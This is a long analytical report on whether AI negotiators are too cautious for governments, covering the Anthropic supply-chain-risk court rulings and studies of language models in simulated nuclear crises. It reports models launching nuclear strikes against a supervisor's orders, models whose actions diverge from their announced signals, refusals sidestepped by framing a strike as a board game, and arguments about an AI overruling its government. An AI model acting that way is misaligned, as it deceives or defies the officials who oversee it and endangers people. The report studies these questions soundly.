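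| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Outcome | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Lin and the majority disagreed partly because they applied differently worded statutes. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may subvert a national security system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that description. The 2018 act covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority gave these words their dictionary meanings and concluded that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes this conclusion, also reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under her narrower statute.

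The judges also focused on different risks. Lin stressed that Anthropic could not interfere with a model once it was running. The majority was concerned with the next model, because the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Both descriptions are accurate, but the majority's is more relevant to a trained disposition, since a supplier can introduce one with any new version. Lin's answer was that the Pentagon tests each version first, and that the government had not explained why testing would miss hidden biases.

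The two courts contradicted each other on free speech. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without any sign of distrust, and Hegseth first raised the supply chain threat after the dispute had reached the press. The government also complained about Anthropic's rhetoric in its own documents. Katsas drew the opposite conclusion from the history, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon kept working with the company and acted only when it rejected the "all lawful uses" term.

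The history can support either account because Amodei refused the term and criticised the government's position in the same public statement. A company could test whether a government was punishing the refusal or the criticism only by refusing in private and saying nothing publicly.

They also disagreed about procedure. Lin found that the government should have heard Anthropic before acting and had shown no urgency that excused not doing so. The majority thought the need to move quickly justified hearing the company afterwards. It also held that any failure to give advance notice did no harm, because Anthropic later responded in full and Hegseth still turned it down in June.

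Henderson disagreed with the majority about the meaning of the 2018 act. She noted that "manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, and read the word as covering similar conduct. In her view, Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means," as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case.

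The act would therefore not cover an honest contractor that openly enforces limits on its product, even if the government disliked them. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She did not decide the free speech question because she had concluded that the statute did not authorise the designation.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves one designation in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed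 rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the majority relied too heavily on a dictionary and that Congress's own words indicate a narrower purpose.

### From weapons to threats

If a supplier trained its model never to make compellent threats and said so publicly, the training could count, on the majority's reading of the 2018 act, as manipulating the product to deny one of its functions. The supplier's wish to prevent wars would be no defence. Officials would still have to find that excluding the model was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. On Henderson's reading, the supplier could not be designated because it had deceived nobody. Under either reading, the government could choose not to buy the model.

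The two cases are only partly alike. The Pentagon objected to losing whole categories of military use, whereas an official can usually make a threat without AI. A foreign ministry might therefore accept a refusal that a general would not. But Michael objected to a supplier's policy preferences in general, and a reluctance to threaten other countries is one. The government's argument that officials should decide on war also applies to decisions about whether to threaten it.

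American diplomats have already lost access to an AI supplier through the dispute over weapons and surveillance, though not because of anything the model did in a negotiation. After Trump's order in February, State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible.

Suppliers also have to consider the size of the penalty. Anthropic feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and said the measures could reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about the designation. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing during the case. The court saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," as quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United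 States Department of War*, and weighed that against judges interfering in military supply during a war.

Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process. A supplier that expected such treatment might remove a cautious disposition from its models before any government asked, so there would be no public dispute.

### Other suppliers and other governments

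OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI has said the agreement allows all lawful purposes but leaves the company in control of its own safety software. In a message to Anthropic staff, which the press obtained, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater," though he was hardly neutral, as a competitor who had just lost the customer. If OpenAI's description is right, the Pentagon accepted a supplier that could still influence how its model behaved, as long as the contract did not forbid lawful uses.

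European governments have published more about human control of weapons than about what a supplier may forbid. NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits its members to "governability," which includes being able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. That would help Averna stop drones that fired when they should not, but it would not have helped on Friday, when the drones were already doing nothing.

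Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI opposes weapons that operate without meaningful, context-appropriate human involvement. The French defence ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2021 but accepted partly autonomous ones under human command. A supplier's ban on using its model for fully autonomous killing would be close to these governments' stated policy, so it should cause less friction than it did in Washington. Neither policy gives a supplier the right to enforce the limit against the government or addresses an AI that is reluctant to make threats.

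China openly requires some suppliers to train values into their models. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, companies that serve the public must uphold "core socialist values." Beijing evidently accepts models with political preferences as long as the state has chosen them. The rules do not apply to systems that are not offered to the public, so they are weak evidence of what the Chinese armed forces demand from their suppliers.

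## Do current models hold back or escalate?

Pentagon officials worried that Claude might refuse to help in a fight. When researchers have let language models run countries in simulated crises, though, the models have mostly escalated, often as far as nuclear threats, and rarely offered concessions. But a model that is passive in one simulation may launch a nuclear strike in another, depending largely on its instructions.

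### The early wargames

Much of the later work builds on a wargame by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each run, eight AI agents using the same model each governed an invented country for 14 simulated days. They chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

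Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes in a policy brief that the most aggressive model was the only one not trained on human feedback. In this training, people rate a model's answers and the developer rewards the model for giving the kind of answers they prefer. The result suggested that ordinary commercial training makes models more restrained, but a single model without human feedback training is weak evidence.

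*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5, in which models took catastrophic actions that nobody had asked for. Stronger reasoning did not prevent this. In some runs, models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. A government would consider such a strike disloyal, as it would a refusal to deliver a threat, but the strike would be far more dangerous.

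### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

The most detailed recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns.

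On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do (its *signal*) and privately chose its action. The signal did not have to match the action, so Payne could measure how often the models bluffed. Both sides moved at the same time, and each could see how well the other's recent signals had matched its actions.

The models chose from 30 actions. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The others escalated from diplomatic protests to conventional war, nuclear threats and finally the destruction of cities. Payne gave each action a number for scoring but showed the models only the descriptions.

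The table leaves out games between copies of the same model when counting wins.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions that roughly matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Games in which it reached the level Payne calls tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |

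While the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, which made its signals believable. When it moved on to more serious nuclear threats and limited nuclear strikes, its actions were harsher than its signals 70 per cent of the time. It never chose all-out nuclear war. Gemini was much less predictable and was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions warned that the side that hesitated would be annihilated.

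GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between games. Without a deadline, it signalled restraint and then acted with restraint. Its opponents learned that they could pressure it, and it lost every game against the other models even though it had the stronger nuclear forces. Its behaviour was the closest in any of these experiments to that of the conflict-averse agent in bargaining theory, and its opponents exploited it much as the theory predicts.

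GPT-5.2 won most of its games that had a deadline. In one, a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat." It ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, it held back for 18 turns, then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes that its opponent had not predicted.

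Payne suspects that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome, but cannot confirm this without access to OpenAI's training methods. The games with deadlines also had different stories from those without, including an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, so the deadline may not have caused the whole change.

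No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their earlier positions, which made up about 7 per cent of all choices. Models de-escalated only by using less force. None of them, in 21 games, made an offer like the joint pilotage that Averna's system proposed to calm a crisis.

The models were not much better at extracting concessions. They made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that," and the opponent took a milder action on the next turn after only 27 per cent of them. These results give a government little reason to expect that a tough AI negotiator would make a similar opponent back down.

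### What the 95 per cent figure measures

News reports about the study often gave the figure of 95 per cent but differed on what it referred to. In King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), the headline refers to signalling, but the text quotes Payne as saying that 95 per cent of games "saw tactical nuclear use." Tactical nuclear weapons are intended for military targets on or near a battlefield. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* used the stronger reading in its headline.

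The paper uses the same percentage for two different results. In 20 of the 21 games, both sides at least announced that they were considering nuclear weapons. In 20 games, at least one side also reached the level that Payne labels tactical use. The exception to the second result was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

However, the label "tactical use" is a little too strong, because a side could count as having used nuclear weapons without firing one. Payne counts every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two that are only threats: targeting the enemy's major cities while demanding surrender, and preparing a final strike. Payne mentions three occasions when a side threatened a strategic strike before anybody had used a nuclear weapon. If these were three separate games and nobody fired later, the share of games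 with actual nuclear use would be 17 in 21, or 81 per cent.

The figure also describes whole games, not single decisions. A game could last 40 turns, and one nuclear strike was enough for it to count. A critical essay on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model chose actions at this level at most 11 per cent of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and a model deliberately chose it in only one of those cases.

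### Did the rules produce the escalation?

The other two all-out wars came from a rule that simulated accidents. Once a side reached the nuclear part of the list, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance each turn of replacing that side's action with a harsher one. GPT-5.2 had chosen lesser actions both times. One objection, raised in the LessWrong essay, is that accidents could only escalate the conflict and that Payne's totals include them. The objection is fair for the figures on nuclear use, but accidents cannot explain why no model made a concession.

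The models also handled accidents badly. At least one accident happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne's instructions prompted the models to consider telling their opponents about the accidents, but none did, and the opponents treated them as deliberate aggression.

The scoring is a bigger problem. On each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession therefore lost ground unless the opponent conceded even more. Averna and Tolmar could both gain by sharing tolls instead of fighting, but in Payne's game one side's gain was always the other's loss, except that both could be destroyed. A sensible player would rarely concede under these rules, so the fact that the models never did is weak evidence about what they would do when a compromise was worth having.

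The instructions also encouraged escalation. One scenario included a warning that allies would defect if the leader looked weak, and another included the line "success requires decisive nuclear action." But the rules cannot fully explain the models' behavior, because GPT-5.2 kept holding back in games where doing so made it lose.

Whether AI models escalate can depend on the goal they are given. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute (League and Dawson, 2026). When the players set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then gave that side an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons.

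They ran each version only a few times and let players write any move instead of choosing from a list, so they do not claim to know why their first two versions were calmer than Payne's. To find out, they propose running a few hundred games with a single model and varying the goal and the format of the moves separately, which would cost little.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training texts instead. League and Dawson quote them as saying that these texts contain much more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the 2024 wargame with Rivera, suspects something similar. According to The Decoder, she told Politico that AI seems to understand "escalation, but not de-escalation." Both explanations could be right. A goal may give a model a reason to press its opponent, and its training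 texts may supply mostly forceful ways of doing so.

### Simulated stakes and human players

Simulations involve no real deaths, and a model may treat a crisis as a game when the prompt reads like one. Leo Keay argues in the RUSI commentary that AI models fighting each other in abstract scenarios offer limited insight into how real crises escalate. Keay prefers detailed scenarios, such as a conflict over Taiwan in 2030, and gives the model military doctrine and historical cases.

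Human players also know that nobody will die, and some groups in the wargames that Schwartz and Horowitz describe launched nuclear attacks. Those games were too different from Payne's for a direct comparison, but they show that an AI's use of nuclear weapons in a simulation is not enough to conclude that it is more reckless than people.

The most useful comparison with humans dates from 2024 and is now old. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and more than a hundred national security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne, whose own study has no human players, describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

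All the models Payne tested also have successors, which may behave differently. The study still shows that a model's restraint can depend on its situation, and anyone testing a newer model would need to check whether its restraint does too.

### How far a change of instructions can calm a model

If goals and wording can make a model escalate, they should also be able to make it more careful. Elbaum and Panter tested this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), using a version of the 2024 wargame. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain.

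They asked the model to write private notes before it acted. In one version, they told it to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking an unwanted response, and in another, to think about ways to de-escalate. Separately, they lowered the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its answers are. Each action had a score, from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear attack, and the table gives the average for each country over ten games.

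| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Notes on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Notes on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation was much less effective, with an 8 per cent reduction. Telling the model what to think about worked better than giving it background information. With the notes on de-escalation, nuclear attacks stopped altogether.

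Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users can control escalation with simple methods. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one small model. Their game also did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so a government could not tell from a lower escalation score whether the calmer agent had avoided a pointless fight or given up something valuable.

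The change was easy to make, which should reassure a government that fears a timid model, since officials could presumably write instructions to make it more forceful. But a badly worded instruction could also change the system's behaviour in a crisis without anybody intending it.

### Advice to different countries

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, have compared models as foreign policy advisers. Their first benchmark, from 2025, had 400 scenarios and more than 66,000 question-and-answer pairs. It covered escalation, military intervention, cooperation and alliances. Seven models chose among fixed responses on behalf of different countries. Elbaum and Panter report that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

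The models were also more likely to recommend escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China, according to CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*. But they strongly favoured cooperation, especially for the United States and Britain. The CSIS researchers warn that this preference may not suit a period of sharper rivalry between great powers. A government worried about timid advice could cite this preference too.

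CSIS later worked with the company Scale AI on *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight newer models on advising real countries in 151 kinds of situation. In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Each model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. But they chose nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

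In this test the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons least often for the United States, at about 10 per cent, and most often for North Korea, at 31 per cent. The earlier benchmark had found more escalation for the United States than for Russia or China. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the later figures cover only nuclear options and come from newer models. Some differences between countries may also be reasonable, since Pakistan, for example, openly threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But a government can't assume that the advice it receives will match a model's average behaviour.

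A model that is cautious in a crisis may also be uncooperative elsewhere. Claude was among the least forceful models in the crisis scenarios, but it turned down arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven. Labels such as "hawk" and "dove" therefore apply only to the kind of decision the researchers tested.

*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), a small, informal test of more recent models, suggests that a model's restraint can depend on the nationality of the enemy civilians. Models had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, but it struck 27 times when they were Chinese. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when it led the United States against China, and never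 when it led China against the United States.

Fitoussi did not find the same pattern in Claude Opus 5.5, a related model, and a few dozen runs reported on a personal website don't support firm conclusions. But if the pattern is real, a Chinese official using Sonnet would have an agent that held back specifically against China's main rival. A test with invented countries could easily miss this, because Sonnet struck in 21 of 32 runs when the enemy was fictional.

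### Refusing the question and playing the game

A model's refusal in conversation is a poor guide to how it will behave in a simulated crisis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When the study presented the decision as a move in an academic board game, all nine models took part.

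In the game, the model advised a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. According to the prompt, the country's leaders expected to win, and launching guaranteed victory. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs when the two sides were level, and in 40 per cent when its side was certain to win without a strike. Claude Opus 4.6 did not launch in either situation, but launched in 90 per cent of runs when its side was losing.

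The language Sonnet reasoned in also affected how often it launched. In a separate test with an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2, so its results show how much one model's behaviour can vary. The differences are large, even allowing for the fact that the percentages measure different things and that a long game gives a model many more chances to use a nuclear weapon than a single question does.

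| Study | GPT-5.2's situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advises a country and chooses one of five responses | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Leads a country with no deadline | Reached the "tactical use" level in 17% of games |
| Payne | Leads a country with a deadline | Reached that level in every game |
| Touchent | Advises leaders who expect to win and face no retaliation (in English) | Launched in every run |

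These results don't support the general belief that AI is too cautious for a state's purposes. A model that refuses an officer's written question may still recommend a strike when the officer describes the same decision as a wargame. The refusal can be a nuisance in a real operation, as it was for the CDC, but it is poor evidence that the model will concede to an opponent.

These studies also don't show that a model would stand firm when a government needed it to. None of the researchers tested an order like the one Averna's minister gave on Monday, to deliver a particular threat to another government, or the one the drones ignored on Friday. A model that chooses to threaten an opponent while playing a national leader might still refuse when an official tells it to deliver a real threat.

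Inconsistency may be the more immediate problem for deterrence. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. All five answers were the same on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If Averna needs its drones to respond to boardings more than 83 per cent of the time, a model whose choices vary this much could fail to deter Tolmar even if it is aggressive on average.

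A government would therefore have to test the exact system it planned to use, with the real instructions, deadlines and country names, and repeat each test many times. Ordinary benchmarks cannot show that a model is tough enough for such decisions, and Matlin argues that they cannot show it is safe either.

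## Is the conflict between loyalty and restraint sharper for states than for other clients?

No client wants an AI negotiator that gives things away. The argument that governments will object sooner and more firmly rests on several differences between states and other clients. The table compares Averna in the strait with a company buying fuel and a person negotiating a salary.

| | A state in a crisis | A company buying fuel | A person negotiating a salary |
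|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a needless concession | Territory, revenue or security, perhaps for good | A higher price until the contract ends | Lower pay until the next rise or the next job |
| If the talks fail | Possibly war | It buys elsewhere | They stay where they are or keep looking |
| Who enforces the deal | Mostly the state itself | Courts | Courts and employment law |
| Who learns of a concession | Often every rival | Perhaps other suppliers | Usually nobody |
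| Power over an AI supplier | Can exclude it, and perhaps compel it | Can switch or sue | Can switch |
| Who claims the right to decide | Officials, on behalf of the public | Managers, on behalf of owners | The person |

### Larger losses on both sides

If Averna gives Tolmar a say in piloting ships, it may never get it back, whereas a company that overpays for fuel can look for a better price next year. In *Hawkish Biases* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon suggest one reason, which is that people quickly come to see gains as their own but are slow to accept losses. After territory changes hands, both sides may therefore feel they are defending what is theirs. The effect is weaker if the winner took the territory only as a bargaining chip.

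But a state also loses more when a negotiation fails. Suppose a client gains 1 by holding out if the other side gives in, and loses 4 if the talks collapse. Holding out is worthwhile as long as the chance of collapse is below 20 per cent. Multiplying both stakes by a thousand doesn't change that threshold, so large stakes alone are no reason to be tough. The ratio of loss to gain matters more, and in a military crisis it often favours restraint. If Averna values sole control of pilotage at 1 and would lose 20 in a naval war, it should hold out only if the chance of war is below about 5 per cent.

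A concession can therefore be the loyal choice. Brewer (2026) gives examples from American history in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Negotiating an Age of Conquest*. In 1846 the United States compromised with Britain over the Oregon boundary, which spared it a second military campaign while it was fighting Mexico. In 1962 it promised not to invade Cuba, and secretly agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey, in return for the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba.

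Governments may still mistake this kind of loyalty for weakness. Brewer writes that American critics of negotiation often invoke the 1938 Munich agreement, which only encouraged Hitler. Before attacking Iran in February 2026, the Trump administration avoided compromise because it believed more pressure would produce a better deal. By June it was still struggling to use its military superiority to get the results it wanted. An AI that had recommended compromise in February would probably have looked timid to the officials it advised, whether or not it was right.

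### Agreements without a court

The company can sue if the fuel supplier fails to deliver, but if Tolmar breaks an agreement on pilotage, Averna has to impose a penalty itself or persuade others to help. An AI that never carries out threats would therefore weaken Averna's existing agreements as well as its position in new talks.

Courts offer a client less protection against its own negotiator. If a company's AI agrees to a bad price and had the authority to do so, a court will usually make the company pay it. A state can sometimes withdraw from a bad agreement more easily, though other states may then trust it less.

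The lack of a court is also a reason not to press an opponent too hard. Brewer points out that a party forced into a deal will try to undermine it when possible, which makes the deal more expensive to enforce. If Tolmar earned something from shared tolls, Averna might need fewer patrols to protect the tolls.

Other clients can be in this position too. A company cannot sue anonymous hackers who have locked its files, and if its AI pays them quickly, other hackers may attempt the same. A family bargaining with kidnappers has a similar problem. These clients could have as much reason as Averna to reject a conflict-averse negotiator, but most companies and families seldom face extortion, whereas states maintain armed forces and diplomats partly to deal with threats.

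### Does backing down invite more demands?

The Averna argument relies heavily on a claim about reputation, that if Averna yields now, Tolmar and others will demand more later. Political scientists disagree about whether this happens.

Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), studied how leaders judged their opponents' threats in crises before the Second World War, over Berlin between 1958 and 1961, and over Cuba in 1962. He concluded that they judged threats by the opponent's power and interests in the current crisis, not by whether it had kept its word before. German leaders believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it favoured Germany, according to Press's article *The Credibility of Power* (2004). The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had backed down over Berlin for four years. Yet *Red lines and red herrings* (2013)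 recounts that senior American officials were convinced during the Cuban crisis that he would attack Berlin if they used force against Cuba.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, used statistics instead of case studies. Their data cover 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to fighting. They counted a country as having backed down if it yielded without using force, and assumed that the effect on its reputation faded evenly over ten years. They then looked at which countries faced new challenges, allowing for military strength, alliances, distance, democracy and each country's number of recent disputes.

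| Comparison | Chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Backed down last year, compared with not in ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the country it had yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Backed down over territory last year, compared with not in ten years (new territorial challenges only) | More than 15 times as high |
| No victory by force in ten years, compared with one last year | 50% higher |

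The two findings can be reconciled because Press studied what leaders said once a crisis had begun, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied whether a dispute began at all. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned that because Britain had not used force to keep its position in Rhodesia, it would not do so for the islands. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, this discussion of the past took place only before the invasion. A historian who read only the records of the crisis would find no direct sign that Britain's reputation had mattered, even though Britain's past behavior had already shaped Argentina's view of how much it cared about the islands.

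In War on the Rocks' *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016), the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objects that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo measured how states fared in earlier disputes, not what other states thought of them. Their results may only show that states that are good at winning disputes face fewer of them. But Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also compared each pair of countries with itself over time, and backing down still predicted new challenges, so a lasting difference between countries is an unlikely explanation. A temporary weakness, such as political turmoil at home, could still cause a country both to back down and to attract challengers.

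Even if the whole effect is real, it may be worth accepting. Suppose Averna normally faces a 3 per cent chance of a new challenge each year. Backing down raises this to 6 per cent, and the extra risk then fades evenly over ten years. Averna can expect about one extra challenge for every six times it backs down, and a challenge may be no more than a threat. A government could reasonably accept that risk to avoid a probable war, but not to avoid a minor clash.

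Replacing a human decision-maker with an AI could make reputation matter more. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that yielding in non-territorial disputes had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, and they could not rule out that it had none. A government that gives way on fishing may care far more about its islands. But a trained disposition to concede might operate in both disputes, so a rival who saw it in one would have reason to expect it in the other. Press's theory supports the same conclusion if an AI controls the response, because the rival then has to consider what the system will do as well as Averna's interests. Removing the system might not quickly restore Averna's reputation, since in the historical data a country's record counted about as much after the leader who had backed down left office.

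Standing firm also carries reputational risks. *Dovish Reputation Theory* (2022), a doctoral dissertation, argues that fighting to demonstrate resolve can backfire. One plausible reason is that a costly war leaves the public unwilling to fight another. But conceding may not prevent later conflict either. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research showing that, among long-standing rivals, countries that have backed down are more likely to start a later dispute. If Averna's ministers felt humiliated by the offer of joint pilotage, they might look for a chance to prove themselves.

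### Power over the supplier

A company that dislikes an AI model can buy another, but a state can also punish the supplier, as the Pentagon did when it blacklisted Anthropic. This power gives a government's objections larger consequences, because a supplier may change a model for all its customers to keep the state's goodwill. But it doesn't make a concession more harmful, so it isn't evidence that loyalty and restraint conflict more for states.

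This power also varies greatly between states. If Averna is a small country buying from an American company, it may have less influence over the supplier than a large bank does. It could ban the product at home, but would then have to find or build another.

### Loyal to the leader or to the country?

A salary negotiator works for one person, who also bears the cost of a bad deal. A state's AI takes instructions from officials, while other people do most of the fighting and paying. Companies have a similar problem when managers take risks with shareholders' money, but shareholders can usually sell their shares.

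*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) analyses how citizens can control a leader who knows more about a foreign conflict than they do. Because citizens cannot tell whether a war was a sensible choice, they have to judge the leader by how it turns out. The threat of dismissal discourages reckless wars, but citizens sometimes dismiss a leader who made the best possible decision. The threat also gives a losing leader a reason to keep fighting, because ending the war would mean losing office, while continuing it offers a chance of staying in power. Downs and Rocke call this "gambling for resurrection."

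Suppose Averna is losing a war with Tolmar. Making peace now would mean a loss of 10. If Averna fights on, it has a 10 per cent chance of a victory worth 20 and a 90 per cent chance of a defeat in which it loses 30. That is an average loss of 25, so Averna would do better to make peace. But if voters will dismiss the prime minister after any defeat, large or small, the prime minister is certain to be dismissed after making peace and has a one-in-ten chance of staying by fighting on. An AI that followed orders to prolong the war would obey its principal but leave the country 15 worse off on average than peace would. If it pressed for peace instead, it would serve the country, but the prime minister would call it disloyal.

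Downs and Rocke consider leaders who are too passive as well as leaders who are too aggressive, so a conflict-averse AI might also help a prime minister avoid a fight that citizens would be right to want. But citizens can also want a war that is bad for them. Kahneman and Renshon note that a slim chance of victory is often enough for followers to support a lost cause, although they are likely to suffer for it. An AI that pressed for peace would then be defying the public as well as the prime minister.

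### The case for leaving war to officials

The usual reply is that neither a machine nor its maker should decide when a leader has stopped serving the country. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Thayer (2026) argues that the terms of war belong to "those most accountable to the American people", not to profit-seeking companies. His organisation, the America First Policy Institute, supported the government in court.

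The principle requires only that officials answer to voters, not that they be wise. Voters may have deliberately chosen a hawkish leader, as in Jackson and Morelli's model, and an AI that quietly softened the leader's demands would undo their choice.

It is harder to say how accountable leaders really are. Downs and Rocke's argument depends on citizens knowing too little to judge a war on its merits, and in an autocracy they may have no way to remove the leader. An AI that had seen the government's intelligence might judge the war better than voters could. But voters would find the AI's decision just as hard to assess, and they could not vote it out for a mistake. The case for an AI that overrules its government is therefore strongest in a dictatorship, where the government is also least likely to permit one.

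MacCleery (2026), in *Defining Moral Reasoning as ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Threatens America’s AI Advantage*, replies that nobody can trust a model with a moral order if it cannot disagree with an immoral one. She also fears that a company ordered to train moral reasoning out of a model might only teach it to hide its motives. Human soldiers are supposed to refuse illegal orders, so armed forces do not demand unconditional obedience from people either. However, many threats a conflict-averse AI would refuse to make are legal, and a soldier who refuses a legal order can be court-martialed.

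The accountability argument is much stronger against some kinds of restraint than others. Monday's refusal left Averna's minister free to send the threat, but Wednesday's offer made a decision that belonged to the government. Advice also leaves the decision with the government, though it can influence it. Introducing a study of 2,881 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, Kertzer (2022) argues that advisers' attitudes to force affect what the state does. Governments accept this influence from human advisers, partly because leaders choose them and know something of their views.

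### Are officials too hawkish to judge?

Whether an AI seems conflict-averse depends on whose judgement it is compared with. Kahneman and Renshon listed seven well-known biases in human judgement and found that nearly all of them favour hawks. They argue that a leader listening to a hawk and a dove will find the hawk more convincing than the hawk's arguments warrant.

Several of these biases would affect how Averna's ministers judged their AI negotiator:

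- **Aversion to concessions.** In one experiment, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted $7.12 to part with it, while people choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.50. Ministers may similarly feel the loss of pilotage rights more than an equal gain elsewhere.
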